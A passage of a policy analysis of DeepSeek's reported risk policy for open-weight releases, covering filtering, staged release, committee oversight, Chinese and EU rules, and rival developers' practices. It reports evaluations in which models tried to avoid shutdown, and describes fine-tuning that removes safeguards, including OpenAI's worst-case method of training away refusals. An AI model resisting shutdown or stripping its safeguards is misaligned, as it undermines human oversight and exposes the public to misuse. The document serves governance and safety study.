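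Cyberattacks are harder to guard against. DeepSeek could remove text about attacks, but a model that reads and writes code well would keep much of the ability. Roland and colleagues built a cybersecurity module from research papers, but they measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into systems. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to weaken this ability in their models, but it does not describe how they would do it or how long the effect would last. No safeguard in this area is reliable enough to count towards a safety margin.

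Almost no safeguard against harmful manipulation survives a release. A model learns to persuade from letters, advertisements, novels and arguments, so there is no small set of documents to remove from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which developers removed toxic or harmful material and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. The explanation suggested in those studies is that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour in order to avoid it.

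Loss of control also depends largely on a model's inclinations, which filtering does not reliably change. But most people who download a model do not want it to resist being shut down, so they have no reason to remove training that prevents this. Safety training could therefore help more here than against deliberate misuse. Ordinary fine-tuning could still weaken it by accident, as fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did with circuit breaking. DeepSeek could check for this by fine-tuning a candidate on harmless business data and repeating the shutdown tests.

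The preference for lasting measures is therefore sensible, but it leaves DeepSeek few options outside biology. It also comes rather late, because DeepSeek assigns a tier to a candidate after training it, while data has to be filtered before pretraining. If the candidate turns out to be L2 in biology, DeepSeek would have to train a new model from scratch to apply filtering, the most durable measure. To avoid this, it would have to predict the tier before training or filter the data for every large model. The second option is simpler and, judging by *Deep Ignorance*, takes fairly little compute.

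### Staged release

To stage a release, DeepSeek might first give a few testers unfiltered API access to a model, then open the hosted service to everyone, and publish the weights some months later. Until it publishes the weights, it can fix any problems people find or stop the release.

The delay can help a lot. If outside testers have a 20% chance each month of discovering a particular flaw, the chance that they have found it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, after three months and about 93% after a year. DeepSeek could then repair the flaw in the weights before publishing them. Companies would also have time to repair software that the model can attack.

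Once DeepSeek releases the weights, the earlier stages give it no extra control. A copy downloaded after a year of careful testing is just as permanent as one downloaded on the first day, and everyone who downloads the model also gets any flaw the testers missed.

Users of a hosted service also cannot alter the weights, so DeepSeek would learn little from a long hosted stage about how well the safeguards withstand further training. It would have to test that on its own copies before release, as OpenAI did with its open models.

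Giving the weights to a small group first would allow such tests outside the company, but someone might leak them. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Starting with a smaller model is safer, because a leak or a mistake then exposes only that model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the smallest version in February and the largest in November, though it could not take back any version once it was out.

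Cheng reports no minimum length for a stage and no condition for moving to the next. A stage with a fixed end date gives defenders time but does not ensure that they use it. DeepSeek could make staging more useful by publishing the weights only after an outside team has tried to undo the safeguards and reported how much effort it took.

### Model cards and licence terms

DeepSeek intends to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. According to Cheng, the card and any technical report must cover at least the model's design and size, its intended uses and known limits, its training data, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in that data. They must also confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, summarise the test results, including outside ones, and give the reasons for the release decision.

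The news site Parameter reports that DeepSeek's own evaluation found R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. A hospital that read this in a model card would know to add its own filters. The card could also recommend settings, such as an instruction to allow shutdown, which worked in Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1 Flash. And DeepSeek could publish its filters as separate software, as Meta has done with Llama Guard.

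The licence is a less certain safeguard, because the policy conflicts with DeepSeek's usual practice. Cheng reports that the licence and acceptable-use terms are to cover the harms in all four risk areas. But in a description of how its models work, DeepSeek promises to publish all its weights under the MIT licence, which permits any use. A separate list of forbidden uses might have no legal force if the licence still permitted everything, so DeepSeek would probably have to use a different licence to make the restrictions binding.

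DeepSeek has written such a licence before. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a website that covers legal terms, describes a DeepSeek licence that forbids uses such as harming minors or discriminating against people. Anyone who passes on the model, or builds another from it, must impose the same restrictions on their own users. According to the summary, DeepSeek can also remotely cut off people who break the terms. It can do this to API customers, but it has no evident way to switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

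A restrictive licence would do little against criminals, who are already breaking more serious laws. It would work better against companies that sell access to downloaded models, since they can be found and have business to lose if sued. DeepSeek could require them to filter dangerous requests and stop offering altered copies. That would restore some of the protection of a hosted service when people use the model through these companies. But the licence would lose some of the legal simplicity that makes the MIT licence attractive, and most of that burden would fall on honest users.

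### Monitoring and security against theft

After a release, DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports and research about its models and accept reports through a published contact channel. Researchers publish the weaknesses they find, and victims sometimes report attacks, but criminals do not disclose which model they used. The evidence will therefore arrive late and omit much of the misuse.

After a credible report of misuse, DeepSeek could still warn companies that run the model, ask download sites to remove altered copies, correct the model card and train the next version differently. It could also use the evidence in its next red-line analysis, where real misuse would be a better guide than estimates.

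Security has to work before a release. Cheng reports that DeepSeek protects its models and infrastructure against unauthorised publication, unauthorised access and theft of the weights, but he does not explain how. *Safety Security Framework* requires at least "SL3", the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and dishonest employees. An August 2025 version from METR (2025) also lists encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access inside the company and guarding against insiders.

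The more DeepSeek relies on withholding weights, the better it has to protect them from theft. Thieves who took an L1 model a week before its release would only get it a week early, but if they took an L3 model that DeepSeek had decided to offer only as a hosted service, they would get everything the policy was meant to keep from them, without the guardrails. DeepSeek would face the same problem if it published a model with its dangerous modules deleted, because the complete version would still be on its servers.

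## Who approves a release and who can check

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee decides whether the company may publish the weights of an L2 or L3 model. DeepSeek set up the committee itself, and its regular members all work for the company.

### How the committee works

The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two deputy chairs. According to Liu Xiaojie, the members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek can invite outside experts when necessary. Guancha reports that the committee also supervises how staff carry out the policy, considers major revisions to it, and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

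The committee seems to act last, after staff have assigned the tiers, applied mitigations and completed the red-line analysis. If it approves the release, DeepSeek publishes the weights and its reasons.

Most accounts leave it unclear whether the committee also has to approve hosted models. Kuai Keji (快科技), in *DeepSeek给AI划红线！模型一到L2 公开权重前还有一道大关* (2026), reports that an L2 model needs explicit approval to be released at all. This supports the broader reading that Cheng's account suggests, so the committee probably has to approve L2 models whether they are hosted or released as weights. None of the accounts covers hosted L3 models, though it would be odd to require less for them than for L2 models.

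They also don't explain who assigns the tiers. A model rated L1 in all four areas can skip the committee, so the staff who choose the benchmarks and reference models could in effect decide whether the committee votes. The committee receives risk-assessment reports, so it could question a doubtful rating, but it has no reported power to change one. DeepSeek could fix this by having the committee confirm any L1 rating with a score close to the boundary.

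### Conflicts of interest

If the committee has seven members, one from management and one from each of the six teams, the management, model, product and operations members would all have professional reasons to want a release, because it would bring customers and recognition for their work. Their four votes would be enough to approve a release by simple majority, even if the safety, legal and policy members objected.

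The press accounts do not mention a voting rule. A two-thirds rule would require five votes out of seven, so at least one of the other three members would have to agree. A safety veto would be an even stronger check. There is a good argument for making approval harder than refusal, because DeepSeek can always release withheld weights later but can never take them back once published.

The safety member depends on DeepSeek for salary and promotion, and may find it hard to veto a model that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls the company, according to a November headline from Yicai. To block a release he wanted, the committee would have to refuse the person with the most power over its members' jobs. The committee also considers major revisions to the policy, so DeepSeek could relax a condition instead of breaking it.

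There are still reasonable arguments for an internal committee. Its members can see unreleased models and confidential test results, question the engineers, and meet within a day if something goes wrong. They also have some reason to be cautious, since a disaster traced to a DeepSeek model would hurt the company badly. But that reason is weaker than it should be, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and investigators may never find out which downloaded model an attacker used.

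Outside experts could help most if they had a vote and a fixed term. Under the policy as reported, DeepSeek decides when it needs them, so it could leave them out of the most contentious decisions. It is unclear from the accounts whether they could vote when they attended.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be strictly and organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. This would be an important safeguard, because the committee relies on the evaluators' results and can hardly correct a biased test it did not run.

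The requirement is plausible but unconfirmed. No other account of the policy mentions it, including Cheng's, which is the most detailed, and those in Yicai Global and Guancha, which both describe the committee at some length. ChinaTechNews published its article after DeepSeek had taken the document down, and it calls DeepSeek a Beijing company, while Yicai Global places it in Hangzhou. But the article's description of the tiers and the committee matches the other accounts, so ChinaTechNews may well have worked from the full text.

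If the evaluators are separate from the release team, how much that separation matters depends on details that ChinaTechNews does not give. For example, the two teams could have separate managers who both report to the same executive. Evaluators would be more independent if they reported directly to the committee, had their own budget and computing power, and earned no bonus for an on-time release. They would also need a way to record disagreements that the release team could not edit.

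### What commissioned evaluators can add

DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI avoided several of these problems because DeepSeek had no say over the findings. The published summary includes unflattering results, such as how often the model tried to avoid being shut down.

DeepSeek chose the evaluator, the model and the timing. The report came out on 26 November, 105 days after DeepSeek launched V4 Pro 0813. It could inform people already using the model and help with later releases, but it came too late for the public to use it to challenge the launch. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator that hopes for another contract has some reason to stay on good terms with the client.

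Concordia AI is fairly well qualified. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models in the EU, chose it as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. The invitation is evidence of experience, but it doesn't establish Concordia AI's independence. Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so it would not be the ideal judge of whether they are strict enough.

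The policy does not appear to require an outside evaluation. Cheng reports that a model card must summarise the evaluation results, including external ones, but DeepSeek could meet that condition by reporting any external tests that exist, without commissioning its own. For an L3 model, it would be better to give an outside team the weights and the draft red-line analysis before the committee votes, and to let the team publish its conclusion whatever the committee decides. With the weights, the team could fine-tune the model, which Concordia AI could not do through an API.

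### What outsiders will see

Outsiders will learn about an assessment mainly from the model card. The table compares what DeepSeek has committed to publishing there with what outsiders could find out independently.

| Matter | What DeepSeek will publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assessment took place | A statement naming the risk areas covered | Very little |
| Test results | A summary and the main conclusions | Most of them, by testing the published weights |
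| Tier in each risk area | No reported commitment | A rough estimate, by testing rival models as well |
| Red-line analysis and safety margin | Reasons for the decision, but not the full analysis | Almost nothing |
| Committee's vote and any objections | No reported commitment | Nothing |

The test results are the easiest thing for outsiders to check, but they can do so only after DeepSeek has published the weights, when it is too late to stop the release. Outsiders know least about the safety margin, which determines whether DeepSeek may publish an L3 model. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek must keep traceable written records of its L3 assessment, but according to ChinaTechNews, the company does not commit to publishing the full analysis. After an accident, an investigator with access to the company could use those records to reconstruct the decision, but a customer or foreign researcher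 could not.

DeepSeek has a legitimate reason to keep some of the analysis private, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could also help real attackers. But the tier, the reference models, the benchmark scores and the committee's vote would barely help an attacker. DeepSeek could publish all of these and remove only the hazardous passages.

Even a short summary would be more than DeepSeek has usually offered. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a 2025 South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated the frontier risks of its models. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not establish the scope or date of the evaluation. Chang and Hsiao write that the Chinese authorities' caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential.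 If they are right, DeepSeek might withhold a worrying result for political reasons as well as commercial ones.

### China's ethics review rules

DeepSeek's committee resembles one that Chinese rules already require. China's 2023 *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, in ETO AGORA's English translation, require an ethics committee to have at least seven members, with one chair and a number of deputy chairs (Article 7). The committee must also write its own charter and set up procedures for managing conflicts of interest (Article 6). DeepSeek's minimum of seven matches the legal minimum for a committee of this kind, so it is not evidence of unusual caution.

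The 2023 measures require some committee members to come from outside the organisation and two-thirds of the members present to support a decision. DeepSeek's policy, as reported, provides for outside experts only when necessary and gives no voting rule, but the full internal rules may include both requirements. If they do not, and DeepSeek means the committee to serve as its official ethics committee, it may fall short of the national standard.

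The 2023 measures require a committee only at organisations whose research may raise ethical problems, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The work that needs review includes AI models that can sway public opinion, and automated systems that make decisions with little human input where lives could be at risk. A general-purpose chatbot with a very large audience could plausibly fall under the first description.

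Ten Chinese government departments adopted additional rules specifically for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and announced them at the start of April. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* reports that they cover scientific research and technology development that may endanger human rights, public safety, health or the environment. DeepSeek's committee has the same Chinese name, 人工智能科技伦理委员会, that the rules use for a company's review body. DeepSeek very probably chose the name with the rules in mind, though none of the accounts reports it saying so.

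A company can set up its own review committee or send its reviews to an outside service centre. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes the same choice. The draft required reviewers to confirm that a technology would not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. DeepSeek's four risk areas do not include the second concern, although its hosted service must still meet the government's political requirements.

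Under the final rules, reviewers consider human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The English text from GMT8 Press also lists the scientific and social value of the work and whether its risks are reasonable. These criteria overlap with DeepSeek's concern about loss of control, but they are much broader than its policy and provide no way to decide whether a particular model's weights are safe to publish.

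The government wants a second review of some activities, including developing models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The company's own committee reviews the work first, and the company then applies to the authorities for an expert review. The experts have 30 days to respond. The committee then makes the final decision and checks the work again at least every six months or so.

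This expert review could provide the outside check that DeepSeek's policy lacks, but DeepSeek might be able to avoid it. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that an activity is exempt if it has met the requirements for regulatory approval in its field. DeepSeek's chatbot already goes through official procedures before it can serve the Chinese public. It is unclear whether those procedures would exempt the development of a new model, and they were not designed to test what someone could do with the model's weights.

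Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes self-review by institutions as the core of China's approach to AI ethics review since 2023. According to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates the system, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other authorities supervise AI. Officials would have to ask DeepSeek for its records to find out how the committee had reached a decision.

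The 2026 rules have limited legal force. Their document number, MIIT Lianke [2026] No. 75, suggests that they are an administrative document ranking below a formal ministerial regulation. Article 16 of China's Administrative Penalty Law bars documents of that rank from creating penalties. To fine a company, an authority would need to use another law, such as the Science and Technology Progress Law, which covers research that violates ethics. Even without the threat of a fine, Chinese companies have strong reasons to follow official guidance, because they depend on the same authorities for permits and support.

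The government is still working out how to apply the rules. In May, MIIT announced a trial programme in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Hangzhou and Beijing both have such zones, so DeepSeek could be among the first companies affected. Xinhua's examples of ethical risks are algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, which are very different from the catastrophic harms in DeepSeek's policy.

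### Other Chinese rules and the industry's commitments

China regulates the services that companies offer to its public more closely than the publication of weights. Xie, Ren and Zhou (解石坡、任正奇、周浪西, 2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, trace the main rules from 2022 to 2026. Providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have to register them with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. If a service that generates text, voices, images or video could have the same effect, the company that provides it and any company that supplies the technology also have to register.

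China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop a model without offering such a service. They clearly cover DeepSeek's website. Because they were written for services, they are hard to apply to weights that a user abroad downloads and runs at home. A Chinese company that used the same weights to run a public chatbot would have to comply for its own service. None of these rules contains a test like DeepSeek's comparison with the world's strongest models.

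A national standard sets more detailed safety requirements for generative AI services, including checks on personal data and copyrighted work in the training text. CSET, which translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, questions in its introduction how well the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when competition is so fierce and companies update their models so quickly. The standard may improve a hosted chatbot's data and answers, but it does not determine who may download a model that is good at hacking.

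China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to support AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment gives the government a basis for more detailed rules but sets no conditions for open weights. More rules may follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the success of Chinese developers had made the country's leaders more confident, and that these leaders had promised to create and improve AI laws. For now, DeepSeek seems to set stricter conditions for releasing its weights than Chinese law does.

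In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close links to MIIT, launched its AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to set up safety teams and manage risks, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and support research on frontier safety. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in January 2025, named DeepSeek among the 17 companies that signed.

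DeepSeek's policy makes those broad promises more specific by setting out tiers and conditions for managing risk and calling for models to be tested without guardrails. But the policy came almost two years after DeepSeek signed the commitments, and a year after the signing, the Future of Life Institute had found no public safety framework from the company. The industry's commitments are voluntary, and the long delay suggests that they put little pressure on companies to publish details.

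### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law and can apply to a Chinese developer, because it covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based. Offering a model as a free download can count as putting it on the market. The duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

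Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk has to do four things:

- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks

DeepSeek's policy addresses most of the same issues as the EU's rules. The main difference is that the EU requires developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, while DeepSeek's policy reportedly requires a report only to its internal committee.

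The Act exempts some open-source models from other duties, such as preparing technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence would normally help its models qualify. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open licence would not spare DeepSeek any of the duties in Article 55. Even when a model is exempt, its developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

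Whether DeepSeek's models count as systemic-risk models depends partly on the computing power used in training. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, where the active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

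6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A later model with twice the active parameters and twice the data would exceed the threshold, at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are high enough. A DeepSeek model could therefore be L1 in all four areas and still be classed as having systemic risk under EU law, and an efficiently trained L3 model could fall below the compute threshold.

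### How the policy compares with the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. DeepSeek's policy closely resembles the code.

| | DeepSeek's policy | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
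| Other risks | None reported | The developer must look for them |
| Safety margin | Required for publishing L3 weights | Required when judging whether any systemic risk is acceptable |
| Outside evaluation | Reported if it exists | Required, with exceptions |
| Who receives the full analysis | DeepSeek's own staff | The European AI Office receives a detailed report |

Both also judge a model by comparing it with other models. Under the code, a developer can do less testing, and may not need an outside evaluator, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would make the new model more dangerous.

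The EU code is stricter than DeepSeek's policy about which models can serve as a reference. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A dangerous model from a careless rival would therefore not qualify. DeepSeek's open-weight reference set consists of the strongest downloadable models, whether or not anyone assessed them. DeepSeek could adopt the code's requirements without giving up the rest of its tier system.

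These similarities do not establish that DeepSeek copied the EU. DeepSeek names the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as the basis for its red lines, and none of the press accounts reports that it credits the EU's code. Researchers and companies in several countries had been discussing the same four dangers for years. The shared term "systemic risk" makes some EU influence plausible, perhaps through Concordia AI, but DeepSeek could also have taken the term from the wider literature.

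No Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, and there is no report that DeepSeek has signed since. Its policy would make signing easier, but it would still have to accept outside evaluation more often and show its analysis to a foreign regulator. The second condition may be harder for a Chinese company to meet.

Enforcing the Act against DeepSeek could also be difficult. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order was about privacy, but it shows how a European authority can act against a hosted service run from China. It did not affect copies of the weights that Italians had already downloaded.

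If an open-weight model proved dangerous, the Commission could demand documents, fine DeepSeek or order it to withdraw the model from the EU market, but it could not delete existing copies either. It could still act against European companies that use the weights. ChinaTechNews notes that those companies may need to run their own safety tests before using a DeepSeek model in high-risk applications, since they will not see the full analysis behind its release.

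## How other developers decide whether to release weights

In the six weeks before DeepSeek published its policy, three other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI (24 October), Tencent (4 November) and Alibaba (16 November), announced that they had limited the hacking ability of their newest models. All three removed material about attacks from the training data. Only Moonshot linked this to a principle about which weights it will publish. The American developers' frameworks are older and mostly more general, although OpenAI put its open-weight models through tougher tests in 2025 than DeepSeek's policy appears to require.

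### Moonshot AI

Moonshot's principle is the closest to DeepSeek's. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It applied this principle to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its open-weight model Kimi K3.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

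Moonshot then compared the release version with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its usual protections switched on. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the release version solved 81.0%.

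That is a small reduction for an attacker who can keep trying. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the unfiltered model would succeed in about 54% of single attempts and the filtered one in about 43%. The filtered model would then solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, which is more than the unfiltered model would solve in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but the filtered model is clearly not a poor hacker and still outperforms Kimi K3.

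The 81% is also hard to reconcile with earlier government tests of Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 achieved no full exploits, while the leading American models achieved them in 20 of 41 tasks. K3.1 Pro may be far more capable than K3, or Moonshot's benchmark may be much easier. Outsiders cannot tell which from the scores, because Moonshot wrote and ran the benchmark itself.

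Moonshot justifies the release by rank. K3.1 Pro, it states, remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot applies the same comparison to later models, its rule will be stricter than DeepSeek's near the frontier and looser below it. Suppose the best closed model scores 78 in cyberattacks today, the best one from three months ago scored 74, and the best open-weight model scores 62:

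| Candidate's score | Moonshot's comparison | DeepSeek's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Publish | L2: publish after a red-line analysis and committee approval |
| 76 | Withhold | L2: the same conditions |
| 80 | Withhold | L3: publish only with a documented safety margin |

A three-month delay would not have held back most open-weight models so far. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the institute measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap keeps shrinking, Moonshot will soon have to either break its principle or hold back a release.

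The principle covers only cyberattacks, and Moonshot AI has not explained who decides whether a model meets it. Moonshot did publish the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release by 4 November, 11 days after the hosted launch. By 3 December, Raschka was ranking it as the best downloadable model.

### Tencent

Tencent removed more kinds of material but published less evidence of the effect. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the subjects Tencent filtered out while training its model Hy4. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program operates without its source code, and penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. Defenders do both every day, so the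 filter probably makes the model less useful to them too.

InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Tencent's security staff tested Hy4 and found no sign of heightened hacking risk. They also found that the model could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. Tencent published no comparison like Moonshot's, so it is unclear whether the filter caused the hacking result or whether Hy4 would have been mediocre at hacking without it.

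Outsiders could check these results once they had the weights. On 4 November, Tencent (2026) said it planned to release the weights and system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, "in the coming days". Eleven days later, Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a machine-written Swedish summary of other press reports, still listed the date as unknown. Tencent may have just been late, and there is no report that it was holding the weights back for safety reasons.

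Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, argues for a mixture of open and closed models. In Techkoll's summary, he points out that attack and defence are harder to separate in biology than in cybersecurity. That is a reason to treat the two areas differently, as DeepSeek does. Tencent has not announced what result in either area would stop it from publishing weights.

### Alibaba

Guancha described both Alibaba's and Tencent's cuts as ways to reduce the risks of publishing weights. That fits Tencent's plans, but Alibaba has not published the weights of the model it altered. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company offers its new flagship only through its own apps and API. The news agency EFE (2026) also describes the model as closed.

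Alibaba kept training data for finding and fixing software flaws and removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures would matter more in a downloadable model, but they still help in a hosted one when a user gets past the filters.

Qwen4-Max's closed weights are weak evidence of caution, because Alibaba has gone back and forth on its best models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the weights of Alibaba's top models had been closed since late 2025. According to the same publisher's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba then offered weights for its next flagship under a custom licence, at first without a technical report or model card. It closed the weights again with Qwen4-Max. No published safety rule explains these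 changes, and Alibaba has obvious commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself, since it sells access to its models.

Alibaba's *Model Governance* page sets out six principles, including safety and controllability, and describes safety work at each phase of a model's life. These principles are too broad to determine which models, if any, Alibaba should publish.

### Whether DeepSeek's policy is China's first

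ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy has been described as China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open weights, but does not say who described it that way. The claim holds up if "policy" means a document with tiers, tests, conditions and an approval body. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot do not appear to have published one, and the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is general guidance for developers rather than one company's rule for its own weights.

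Moonshot announced a principle for open weights 40 days before DeepSeek, applied it to a model and published the scores. DeepSeek's policy is much broader, but DeepSeek has not yet made a public decision under it. It would be more accurate to call DeepSeek's policy the first comprehensive one of this kind from a Chinese developer.

The timing suggests that all four companies were responding to the same pressure. Reuters mentions a series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world. AsiaOne reports that in mid-October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so a developer might wonder whether such a rule would cover the release of a strong hacking model. The proposal was still a draft, and it is only a guess that it influenced any of the companies.

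### OpenAI's worst-case test

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release twice that summer, the second time to run more safety tests. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

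They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests by rewarding it for complying. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its skills in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text.

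OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could significantly help people cause severe harm. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High in both areas. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group therefore concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the training.

OpenAI also compared the altered model with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Even without malicious training, those models came close to matching it on most of the biology tests. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but would not advance it substantially. The comparison was cautious because attackers could fine-tune the rival models too, which would probably narrow or reverse the difference.

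In DeepSeek's terms, OpenAI compared the candidate with both a fixed level of danger and the best open-weight models, using an altered copy's score each time. It made both comparisons even though the one with open-weight models was reassuring. DeepSeek also uses both comparisons, but it reportedly requires tests only of the model as released and requires no red-line analysis at L1.

OpenAI's test did not cover manipulation or show whether fine-tuning could make the model harder to control. The result is more convincing because OpenAI's researchers had far better training systems than most attackers, but someone with newer methods or better data could go further than they did. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method, but it ran the test and made the decision itself.

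The results are now mainly of historical interest. Import AI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro falls between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both newer than o3, on the UK institute's tests of narrow hacking skills. A new OpenAI model could therefore be much stronger than gpt-oss without exceeding what people can already download. It might still fail the fixed test, since OpenAI began treating some of its closed models as High in biology in July 2025, before it released gpt-oss.

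In October 2025, OpenAI followed gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, open-weight models that classify content according to a policy the user writes. Companies can use them to build some of the filtering that a downloaded model lacks. OpenAI has since changed its wider safety practices. Liu Xiaojie reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI described risk controls from training to deployment and disclosed that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. The 2025 test is good evidence of what a developer can do before publishing weights, but a less reliable guide to what OpenAI would require now.

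### Meta and Amazon

Meta wrote its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was still the best-known American advocate of open weights. The framework starts with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then works back to scenarios that could cause them. One scenario is a fully automated break-in at a large company with a well-protected network. That scenario is more specific than anything in the press accounts of DeepSeek's red lines.

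Meta sorts models by how much they would contribute to such a scenario. If a model would "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If a model would help significantly but not enough to enable the scenario, Meta does not release it and limits access to a small research team. Meta can release models that would contribute less than that. Senior decision-makers review the evidence and do not base the decision on any single test score.

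The word "uniquely" makes what otherwise looks like a fixed threshold depend on what other models can do. If a rival released a model that gave attackers the same help, Meta's model could drop out of the top class. It might still fall in the second class, whose models Meta also withholds.

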